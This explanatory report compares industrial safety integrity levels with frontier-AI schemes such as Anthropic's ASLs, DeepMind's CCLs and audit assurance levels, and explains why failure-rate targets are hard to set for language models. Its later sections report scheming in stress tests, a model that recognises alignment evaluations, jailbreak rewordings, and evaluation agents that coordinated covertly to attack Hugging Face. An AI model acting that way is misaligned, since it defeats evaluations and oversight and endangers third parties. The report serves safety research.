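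A new automotive project would again give a number a central role. In September 2026, 王 (2026) reported in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* that China's standards administration had approved the start of work on an international standard for AI safety in vehicles. Chinese and American experts are leading the project jointly, with participants from Germany, France, Japan and elsewhere.

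Li Bo, a senior researcher at a Chinese institute for automotive standards, said the new standard should turn general safety principles into measurable criteria and practical protective measures for automated driving. Li called the failure rate a key figure and put its limit at one incident per 10,000 operating hours. The project would divide this allowance among the AI subsystems in different driving scenarios.

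Li's limit of one incident in 10,000 hours is a rate of 10⁻⁴ an hour. The SIL 1 band for continuous use runs from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, so the limit is ten times the top of the band and 100 times the bottom. If a million cars each drove for an hour a day, the limit would permit 100 incidents a day.

Li did not define an incident, so it is unclear whether that is alarming. If an incident means a dangerous failure of the driving function, the target is too weak for any SIL. If it means any time the AI misjudges something or hands over to a person, most incidents may be harmless, and the rate of dangerous ones could still fall within a SIL band. For example, if one incident in 100 were dangerous, the dangerous failure rate would be 10⁻⁶ an hour, at the strict end of SIL 1. The standard will need a definition of an incident and evidence for the share that are dangerous.

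An advantage of this target is that developers can test whether a system meets it. By the 3/p rule, 30,000 hours without an incident would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁴ per hour. A hundred cars driving eight hours a day would log those hours in 38 days. Thomas had described the same rate as the practical limit of heroic testing.

Dividing the allowance makes the test longer. If four subsystems each received a quarter, each would have a limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ an hour and would need 120,000 incident-free hours. The division also requires a rule for deciding which subsystem caused an incident. A collision may happen only because the camera reported a cyclist slightly late and the planning software also braked slightly late. But one subsystem may also correct another's mistake, so a whole function can be more reliable than its components, as Lohn points out.

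Scenarios complicate the division further. If snow accounts for 1% of driving time, a car could have an incident every 1,000 hours in snow and use only a tenth of the total allowance, but drivers in snow would face ten times the permitted average rate. The standard could prevent this by setting a separate limit for each scenario, but developers would then need enough test hours in each one.

### Why railways keep AI out of high-SIL functions

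Railways apply the numerical bands more directly. Lefebvre Renard and other engineers at the train maker Alstom report in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the industry currently uses AI only where safety does not depend on it, such as predicting when track equipment will need maintenance. On the Copenhagen Metro, door management is SIL 3. The functions that set the speed profile and prevent trains from taking conflicting routes are SIL 4, with a tolerable hazard rate between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour.

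Lefebvre Renard and colleagues say that AI models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy, which falls far short of these rates. The comparison is incomplete, because accuracy is measured per prediction and a hazard rate per hour of operation. The formula suggested above for λ_AI can connect them. At ten images a second, a camera system with 99% accuracy makes 360 errors an hour. It would meet the upper limit for SIL 4 only if no more than about one error in 36 billion led to a hazard. Even for SIL 1, the limit would be one in 36 million.

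Combining several images would remove some errors, but an unusual obstacle might confuse the model in all of them. The conclusion therefore holds even though the comparison is incomplete, at least for a model that has to detect obstacles without other protection. Inputs unlike the training data also remain a problem, even for very accurate models.

The Alstom engineers recommend research on robustness, operating conditions and explanation. For robustness, one promising tool is a certificate that a small change to an input cannot change the model's answer. If f is the model, x an input and δ a change to it, a certificate of size c guarantees that:

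f(x + δ) = f(x) whenever the size of δ is less than c

Some networks make it easy to calculate a certificate, an amount the input can change without switching the answer, because their designers limit how quickly the outputs can change. Suppose the score for "obstacle" is higher than the score for "clear track" by m, and neither score can change by more than K times the change in the input. The answer then cannot switch until the input has changed by at least m ÷ 2K. If the certificate is too small, the system can use another method or refer the decision to a person. But the certificate only shows that the answer is stable, so it could be large even when the model classifies a fallen tree as clear track with high confidence.

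Engineers can also define the conditions in which a model may operate. In an example from weld inspection, the limits cover image brightness, rotation of up to 30 degrees either way and displacement of up to 5 millimetres. Outside those limits, the system should not rely on the model. The definition gives the range of permitted conditions but not how often each occurs, so it supplies only part of the operational profile needed to estimate a failure rate. If conditions change and developers retrain the model, they may also have to revise the definition, which is slow and expensive.

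Explanations might let an assessor check a model's reasoning, but Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that most explanation methods only approximate that reasoning after training. One common technique, which scores each input's influence, can mislead when the inputs are closely related. For now, they trust an explanation only if the model is simple enough to understand directly, such as a small decision tree. Engineers can often treat such a model as Class I under TR 5469, but it probably could not recognise an obstacle on the track in a camera image.

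## Proposals to grade assurance for frontier models, 2023 to 2026

Companies and researchers have proposed several sets of levels for frontier models since 2023, even though failure is harder to define for these models than for a train's obstacle detector. The detector has one task, whereas the developer of a frontier model cannot foresee most of the uses people will find for it. Most of the schemes grade a model by what it can do and require safeguards to match, but one grades how far outsiders can rely on an audit.

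### AI Safety Levels in 2023

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first scheme to grade assurance for frontier models in September 2023, as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them.

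Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on biosafety levels, the US government's grades for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. More dangerous organisms require stricter containment, such as sealed rooms and filtered air, but nobody first calculates how many escapes a year would be tolerable. The ASLs likewise require stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities, without setting the tolerable accident rate on which a SIL calculation depends.

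A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023) turned the levels into a proposal for binding law. The institute, a non-profit organisation, adapted Anthropic's descriptions for the first three levels and wrote its own for the fourth:

| Level | Abilities | Training computation | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No meaningful risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program | – | Nothing | Nothing |
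| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but little more help than a search engine | – | Developer registers with a national authority | National authorities audit the model |
| ASL-3 | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or some ability to act autonomously | 10²⁶ operations | National authority approves a safety plan | National authorities approve an assessment that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level |
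| ASL-4 | Potential to lead to AI that matches human experts at all economically valuable mental work | 10²⁷ operations | International agency approves a safety plan | International agency certifies a formal proof of safety |

A model reaches a level if it meets either the description or the computing figure. The computing figure is easier to apply because a developer can calculate it before training starts. The institute wanted an international agency to be able to lower the figures as training methods improved.

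ASL-3 is the closest equivalent to a SIL in any of these schemes. The developer would have to estimate the probability of various harms, as engineers do for aircraft and nuclear plants, and include the chance that someone deliberately attacks the model. But the institute did not suggest a figure for the authorised level or explain how to make the estimate. It compared 17 proposals for governing AI, including its own, and found numerical limits on risk in only four, which did not include Anthropic's policy.

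ASL-4 is stricter than SIL 4 because it would require a formal proof, whereas SIL 4 lets developers choose an alternative to formal methods. The proof would have to cover cybersecurity, a kill-switch that nobody can remove, and "alignment with human values". Engineers can prove only what they can state precisely, and Salay and Czarnecki could not fully specify even what a pedestrian is, so the requirement might amount to a ban.

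### Anthropic's levels since 2023

Anthropic later used the levels mainly to grade safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines an ASL Standard as a set of technical and operational measures. When a model reached certain capability thresholds, Anthropic had to upgrade to the ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects the model's parameters from theft, or the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which guards against misuse. This brought the scheme closer to SILs, which also grade the protection rather than the source of danger.

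In October 2024 Anthropic described four planned layers of protection against misuse:

- rules on who may use the model, and with which safeguards
- classifiers, which are AI models that check requests and answers as they occur
- slower monitoring that analyses answers in more detail afterwards
- a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round the safeguards.

A plant engineer would try to assign each layer a risk reduction factor and multiply the factors. Anthropic's plan gave no such factors, and multiplying them would be valid only if the layers failed independently.

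Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin for growth in the models, but Anthropic could not predict such a margin with confidence using its methods. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

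Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was a complete rewrite that put the notes on ASLs in an appendix. The main sections cover industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap of safety goals, and Risk Reports meant to quantify the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow, but said the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic applied the policy and how its competitors reacted. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, as the current version.

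The policy still has capability thresholds, and they are hard to word and apply. One concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 specified that it means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. The two could differ considerably if progress also depends on scarce computing power. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier threshold for AI research, but admitted that such decisions were becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

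The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) expresses many likelihoods in words. One part concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. A central claim is that severe misalignment of an unknown kind, affecting a model's behaviour generally, is "very unlikely". The four supporting claims use only the weaker terms "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weaker reasons can justify a stronger conclusion, but only to the extent that they do not share a flaw.

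Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request outside reviews of these reports, and it can approve the reviewers. The August report also includes a review by Claude, which is not independent because the report is about Claude models.

Since version 3.1, Anthropic's policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause development whenever it sees fit, so it does not need a capability threshold to hold back a model. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security measures keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and argued that the danger depends partly on whether developers are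 willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind published its own framework in 2024. It defines Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) as thresholds at which a model may pose "heightened risk without additional mitigation". McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe the four areas in the 2024 version:

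- Autonomy: the model can acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself.
- Biosecurity: it can help a non-expert develop a known biological threat, or an expert develop a new one.
- Cybersecurity: it can fully automate attacks.
- AI research: it can greatly speed up the development of AI.

Google DeepMind planned to test for early signs of these abilities to give researchers time to develop safeguards. Its safeguards against misuse have four grades of their own. The lowest consists of safety training and filters, and the next adds the industry's usual protections and regular red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. The third requires a safety case that incidents will stay below a prescribed level. The highest would prevent all access to the dangerous ability, but how to do so was still an open research problem.

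The third grade resembles a failure-rate target, but McDermid and colleagues point out that even one incident would be too many if it meant a biological attack. They suggest counting an incident whenever a safeguard has to act. Several safeguards would then have to fail before anyone was harmed.

But the safeguards may fail together. McDermid and colleagues warn that models trained on the same data are likely to share limitations, and so are safeguards adapted from the same underlying model. They raise the same concern about proposals to use one AI system to assure the safety of another.

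### Grading a model apart from its use

McDermid and colleagues call work on a model's general abilities "upstream" safety, and the traditional assessment of a system in the setting where people will use it "downstream" safety. They give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it touches frail people, so engineers limit its force. In a factory, the people most at risk may be maintenance staff, who need a way to disable the robot before they start work.

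A SIL is a downstream measure because it applies to a particular function in a particular installation. ISO 26262 lets suppliers analyse a component before they know which car will contain it, but McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor. The analysis has to cover every arrangement a carmaker might choose, such as one motor on the rear axle or one in each wheel. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

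They also argue that a CCL does not describe a hazard or a failure. A model able to acquire computing power could use it harmlessly, for example to produce pictures of cats or look for signs of cancer. The nearest engineering term they find is "particular risk", an event with far-reaching consequences. Their example is an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts the power, hydraulic and fuel lines.

Context also affects how to read test results. In some published tests, jailbreaks succeeded tens of percent of the time, whereas a traditional safety target might be at most one failure in a million operations. McDermid and colleagues say that this gap looks very large, but that nobody can judge whether it is acceptable without knowing how people will use the model.

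One proposal is to connect upstream testing of models with downstream safety engineering. Upstream tests would identify general ways a model can fail, and downstream engineers would examine what each failure could do in their own system. For instance, a model may perform worse on inputs unlike its training data, so engineers would check whether a driving system trained on French roads misreads German signs. Regulators could divide the work similarly. A national AI regulator would oversee direct uses of general models and dangers that cut across sectors, while a shipping regulator, for example, would oversee AI that plans voyages. A model could then have a capability level, and a function that uses it could have a separate SIL.

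### The comparison with SILs

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare the company schemes directly with SILs. They call ASLs and CCLs a "potential analogue", since both set out abilities that developers must guard against. But the company levels rest on voluntary commitments rather than the industry standards that usually support SILs. They would like standards for the individual hazards within the company levels, as carmakers have in ISO 26262, and think these could clarify the process developers follow and the measures they use.

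They acknowledge "long-standing reservations about SILs", citing McDermid's 2001 doubts about the evidence behind SILs, but do not explain how standards for frontier AI would avoid the same problem. New method tables could make developers more consistent without establishing how much safer each level is.

The comparison is part of a broader criticism of safety cases for frontier AI. Researchers often justify safety cases by citing their success in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails unless AI developers also adopt those industries' methods. They object most to safety cases that rely mainly on tests of a finished model. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test flights end without a crash. A standard modelled on IEC 61508 would therefore have to cover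 the choice of training data and the training process, as well as filters around the finished model.

One proposal uses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as an example. A model learns about such weapons from its training data, and developers cannot remove the subject completely. They can use people's ratings of the model's answers to train it to refuse dangerous requests, and then train it to reason about written safety rules before answering. A named person must then accept the remaining risk or pay for more protection.

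Feakins and colleagues also cite work by OpenAI and the AI testing company Apollo Research on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. In stress tests, training reduced the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. An engineer might call this a risk reduction factor of at least ten, enough for SIL 1, but the tests do not show how often a model would scheme in ordinary use.

Some AI risks do not fit the SIL calculation. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity seems infinite. For the pressure vessel, engineers divided a tolerable accident frequency by the demand rate to get the required probability of failure. If no frequency of extinction is tolerable, that probability is zero, and no level is high enough. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British principle of reducing risk "as low as reasonably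 practicable", under which a developer may stop adding protection when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The developer must still estimate the benefit, which is hard when the possible harm has no limit.

Another weakness of the analogy is that capability thresholds and SILs measure different things. A capability threshold indicates how much harm a model could do, just as the size and contents of a vessel indicate how bad a rupture could be. A SIL grades the shutdown system that prevents the rupture. Anthropic's ASL-3 Standards grade safeguards, so they match a SIL better than the CCLs do.

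### Capability in place of likelihood and severity

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Established industries instead set limits on how likely a given harm may be. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death above 10⁻⁴ a year is unacceptable, and one below 10⁻⁶ is broadly acceptable.

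A capability threshold shows that a certain harm is possible, but it leaves out much of what determines how likely the harm is. A model offered to 100 million members of the public would probably attract far more attempts at misuse than the same model offered to 100 vetted laboratories. Choosing safeguards from the model's abilities alone is like choosing a SIL from the contents of a vessel without considering how often its pressure gets too high.

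Thresholds are practical because a developer can test for an ability before release, whereas likelihood is much harder to measure. Some companies would stop development or release when a model reaches a threshold, while others would apply a particular set of safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often leave out a safety margin for errors in testing or unexpected improvements, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for one.

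Many companies also judge a model by the risk it adds to a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Total risk can then grow unnoticed. If each model is allowed to be 5% riskier than the one before, the risk can double after 15 releases. Ziosi and colleagues also found little guidance on how to combine different risks into a decision about release, so it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule a release out.

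### Grading confidence in an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how confident an outside auditor can be in a conclusion about an AI company's safety and security. An audit at a high AAL could conclude with great confidence that the company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Typical length | Auditors' access | What they could still miss |
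|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internal workings of key systems, safety records and staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or hardware |
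| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, with tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

For these levels, Brundage and colleagues draw on auditors' distinction in other industries between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance, and note that aviation and nuclear power also use the idea of reasonable assurance. For AAL-4, they draw on the verification of arms-control treaties, where inspectors must assume that a government may cheat. They do not give SILs as a precedent for these levels.

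Bloomfield and colleagues derived a formula for an expert with a doubt x that a system's probability of failure exceeds y. A more thorough audit reduces x but does not determine what y should be, which is how an AAL differs from a SIL. Brundage and colleagues do not put a number on either x or y. Two audits, one at AAL-1 and one at AAL-3, might both find no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The AAL-3 finding would deserve more trust, but neither audit would give a rate of harmful answers.

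AALs also cover much more than a single safety function, because Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company. An audit of a public chatbot might overlook a riskier model that only employees use. A small change to a filter could make last month's results outdated. If thieves copied a model's parameters, they could run it without the safeguards the auditors had approved.

The AALs do resemble IEC 61508 in one respect, which is that auditors are more independent at higher levels. IEC 61508 likewise requires assessors to be more independent at higher SILs. At AAL-1, a small team makes standard declarations about conflicts of interest. At AAL-3, several accredited auditors take part, someone other than the company pays them, and an oversight body can inspect their work.

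Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The recommended level therefore depends largely on how close a company is to the frontier, not on a hazard analysis like the one that determines a SIL. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4, the two highest levels, could cost several million dollars a year, and neither was feasible in January 2026. They thought that with prompt investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

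### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | What triggers a level | Is a failure rate set? | What it requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SILs | The risk reduction that a safety function must provide | Yes, a band for each level | Development methods that become stricter with the level | An independent person at SIL 1, rising to an independent organisation at SIL 4 |
| Future of Life Institute's ASLs (2023) | A model's abilities or its training computation | Regulators would set a limit on risk at ASL-3, but the proposal has no figure | Audits at ASL-2, a risk estimate at ASL-3 and a formal proof at ASL-4 | National authorities, and an international agency at ASL-4 |
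| Anthropic's ASLs | Capability thresholds | No | Safeguards against theft and misuse, and Risk Reports since 2026 | Anthropic, with some outside review |
| Google DeepMind's CCLs (2024) | Capability thresholds in four areas | No, though one grade of safeguards limits the number of incidents | Security measures and four grades of safeguards against misuse | Google DeepMind, with red-teaming |
| AALs (2026) | How advanced the company is and how much confidence people need in the audit | No | Longer audits with deeper access | Outside auditors, with stricter independence at higher levels |

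## Why a failure-rate target is hard to give a trained general-purpose model, 2024 to 2026

A SIL is based on a tolerable failure rate, and none of the schemes for frontier models specifies one. Their designers may not have reached that stage yet, but the way developers build these models and the way people use them also make such a rate hard to define and harder to check.

### Eight stages of critical-system engineering

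Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight stages. For the pressure vessel's shutdown system, engineers would do roughly the following:

1. Describe the environment: the vessel, the process that feeds it, the staff, and the sensors with their ways of failing.
2. State what the system must achieve, such as keeping the pressure below a limit.
3. Analyse the hazards.
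4. Write safety requirements, including acceptable failure rates.
5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work, such as which reading opens the valve.
7. Build the system and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
8. Argue in an assurance case that all this work is enough.

Learned behaviour undermines stages 6 and 7 because engineers verify ordinary software largely by understanding how it works in every circumstance, and they seldom have that understanding of a trained model. General-purpose use undermines stages 1 to 5 because the developer of a frontier model doesn't know what equipment, users and hazards will surround it. In aviation, by contrast, the US regulator certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and it assesses software as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

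Hazard analysis for frontier models is also immature. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. For some risks, such as loss of control over an AI system, analysts have no relevant historical data.

Limiting the model to a narrower use solves only part of the problem. A phone company that uses a frontier model just to answer billing questions can describe the environment, analyse the hazards and write safety requirements itself, but it still cannot specify how the model will arrive at its answers.

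An engineer can count failures without knowing how a system works, but counting alone rarely lets conventional engineers establish a very low failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain what design and review add. Suppose careful design and review make engineers 95% confident that a system has no faults. After n hours of testing without a failure, they can expect about 10n more failure-free hours. For an observer without that prior confidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 9% chance of 10n more hours without a failure.

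Engineers can then extend the claim in steps. They put a few copies into service, use the first year's record to justify more copies in the second, and so on. The developer of a frontier model cannot begin this way, because no one can be 95% confident that a model is faultless when everyone knows it has faults.

Counting failures from the outside is what remains. For a system that responds to separate demands, Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the calculation:

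failure probability = sum over all demands x of P(x) × F(x)

P(x) is the share of demands in use that are of type x. F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not, or the probability of failure if the same request can produce different answers. Using the formula requires a way to recognise a failure, a definition of a demand and a known P. Testers can estimate the sum from a sample only if they account for any dependence between the results and the system behaves in the test as it will in use. All five conditions are hard to meet for general-purpose models.

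### Deciding what counts as a failure

Bloomfield and Rushby define a failure as a departure from behaviour that someone has specified or implicitly expects. The valve's specification defines what counts as a failure, but most expectations of a frontier model are implicit and differ between users. The facts in an email may be right or wrong, but whether its tone is acceptable depends partly on the sender.

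A model's measured failure rate depends on whether refusals count as failures. Zhou and colleagues, cited by Zhao, found that models tuned to follow instructions were more often correct than models without that tuning, but also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers, some of which people overlooked. An assessor who counts refusals as failures could rank the models differently from one who counts only wrong answers. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats reliability as relative to a stated definition of failure and a scoring process, not as a fixed property of the model.

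A narrower claim avoids much of this difficulty. In Zhao's example, a company would accept a model for handling billing disputes only with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure, such as disclosing private account details or falsely reporting that the dispute is over. The 2.5% limit is illustrative, but a company could test it. By the 3/p rule, 120 conversations representative of real use and without a serious failure would be enough.

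Measuring much lower failure rates requires a very accurate judge. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is dangerous, and an AI model that checks the answers wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. In a million answers, it will flag about 1,000 harmless ones and at most ten dangerous ones. People can review the flagged answers, but nobody will read the other 999,000 to find what the judge missed. A second AI judge may not help, because agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share.

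The lack of a specification therefore rules out a single failure rate for everything a model does, but not a rate for one named kind of failure.

### Choosing the unit

People query language models billions of times a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). At a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per request, the strictest figure in the low-demand SIL table, a service handling a billion requests a day would fail 10,000 times a day.

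The table for continuous use leads to a very different requirement. A limit of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour for the whole service, shared among about 42 million requests an hour, works out as:

10⁻⁸ ÷ (4.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ failures per request

Both starting figures are at an edge of the SIL 4 range, but the resulting limits differ by a factor of about 40 billion. Confirming the stricter limit by the 3/p rule would take all of the service's traffic for 34,000 years.

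Neither table was meant for chatbots. Chatbot requests are far too frequent for the low-demand table, and engineers normally apply the other table's hourly limits to a single installation. Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures an hour, for example, applies to each aircraft, not to the world's fleet. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot might be a rate per user. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per request, someone who makes ten requests a day would meet a failure about once in 27 years.

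The sensible unit for a failure-rate limit depends on who would be hurt. If a bad answer harms only the person who asked for it, a limit per user may be reasonable. If one bad answer could help somebody start an epidemic, the risk to everyone else depends on the total number of such answers, so the limit should apply to the whole service.

For long tasks, developers must also choose whether to measure failures per step or per task. An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task by taking actions over many steps, might take 1,000 steps with a 10⁻⁵ chance of a dangerous failure at each, and would then fail on about 1% of tasks. A developer could truthfully report either figure, so a target means little unless it specifies the unit. This is the easiest of the obstacles to remove, because it only requires agreeing on a unit.

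### A profile that moves

The demands on a pressure vessel's protection vary in a few physical ways, but a frontier model's operational profile covers users, purposes, languages, earlier conversation and any documents the model consults, all of which change. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. The model would fail on 13% of a user's questions if nine tenths of them resembled the easier set and the rest resembled the harder one, and on 41% if the proportions were reversed.

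Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model fails. Nothing guarantees that a model will treat two equivalent requests alike, whereas a calculator that ignores spaces must give the same result however someone spaces the sum. Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguards, and estimated how often several models would answer harmfully. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², but for the worst rewording it was 1.5 × 10⁻³, or 300 million times higher. Ordinary sampling could not practically confirm the lower figure, but it did confirm that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

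Attackers make the profile depend on the model's failures, because someone who finds a wording that works can repeat it and publish it. For another request in the same experiment, the worst rewording made Phi-4 answer harmfully an estimated 19% of the time. If one request in 10,000 used a wording like that, the service's overall failure rate would be at least 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, however safe the other requests were.

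Repeating a harmful request can also get a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When the model gave only its single most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

Developers can keep records of millions of real conversations, which is an advantage over plant engineers. These records are good evidence about common requests but poor evidence about rare ones. OpenAI has estimated how often its models misbehave by simulating conversations like those in deployment. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, report that this method loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough. A record also applies to only one configuration, so a new model version,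 system prompt or filter can invalidate it, just as a repair restarts the count for ordinary software.

### Failures that come together

Copies of a model share the same weights, the numerical parameters set in training, so a request that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too. Earlier answers in a conversation also affect later ones. Zhao warns that 2,000 responses may therefore contain much less information than 2,000 independent trials.

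A standard formula for clustered samples shows how much less. If n results come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, then:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 2,000 responses come from 100 conversations of 20 turns each, and responses within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only as much evidence as about 190 independent trials. Testers who overlooked this would claim a failure rate about ten times lower than their evidence supports.

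In service, linked failures can also do more damage than you would expect from the average rate. An average of 10,000 failures a day could mean unrelated mistakes spread fairly evenly over the year, or 3.65 million failures on one day and none on the others.

Agents can also influence one another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of joining, about 12 would have done so. It is also unclear whether to count the attack as one failure or 700.

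Engineers of conventional systems would add a different kind of protection. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this to make AI systems safer too, but the benefit is hard to quantify because of the usual doubt about whether failures are independent.

### Tests that a model may recognise

A frontier model's behaviour can depend on signs in its input text that it is being tested, whereas a shutdown valve opens the same way whether or not an inspector is present. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it behaves as its developers intend.

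That figure does not show that suspicion made the model behave better, but it does make it harder to turn a test result into a failure rate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test 96% of the time during testing, testers will record misbehaviour in 0.4% of cases. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real situations, the rate in use will be 9%, more than 20 times higher. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 0.4% more precisely.

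### Estimating failures too rare to observe

The best counterargument is that researchers can now estimate the probability of events they would almost never observe. If so, the enormous sample sizes required under the 3/p rule are no longer a decisive objection to setting a failure-rate target.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often small language models would choose a particular token (a word or part of a word) when given random text of a defined kind. The probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion samples for each model and type of text to obtain the true figures, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be of much use.

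Their more successful approach was importance sampling, in which testers deliberately choose inputs that make the event more likely and then correct for having done so. If p(x) is the normal probability of input x and q(x) its probability in the test, then:

probability of the event = average of F(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x) over the test inputs

Suppose a failure normally occurs once in a million runs, and testers find a way to produce it once in ten. If every failing input is 100,000 times more common in the test than in normal use, each test failure counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. A thousand test runs would yield about 100 failures, and 100 ÷ 100,000 ÷ 1,000 gives the normal failure rate, 10⁻⁶.

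The other approach uses the model's internal states. Wu and Hilton split each final state into two parts and recombined parts from different runs as if they were independent, so 65,536 real states yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. It may still prove useful where testers cannot find any input that causes the failure.

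These were tiny models with one to four layers, and the event was a single token. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) also point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu's own method was often more accurate than recombining the parts. But recombination scored better when they penalised underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate rare probabilities, which a safety assessor would usually prefer to underestimating them.

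Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with much larger models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each query they estimated an elicitation probability, the chance that one answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then studied how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. If Q(n) is the level that one query in n exceeds, their data roughly followed:

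−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

They fitted the constants C and k to the ten highest values. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the formula shrinks it by another quarter for each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about 10^(−2.25), or 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 2%.

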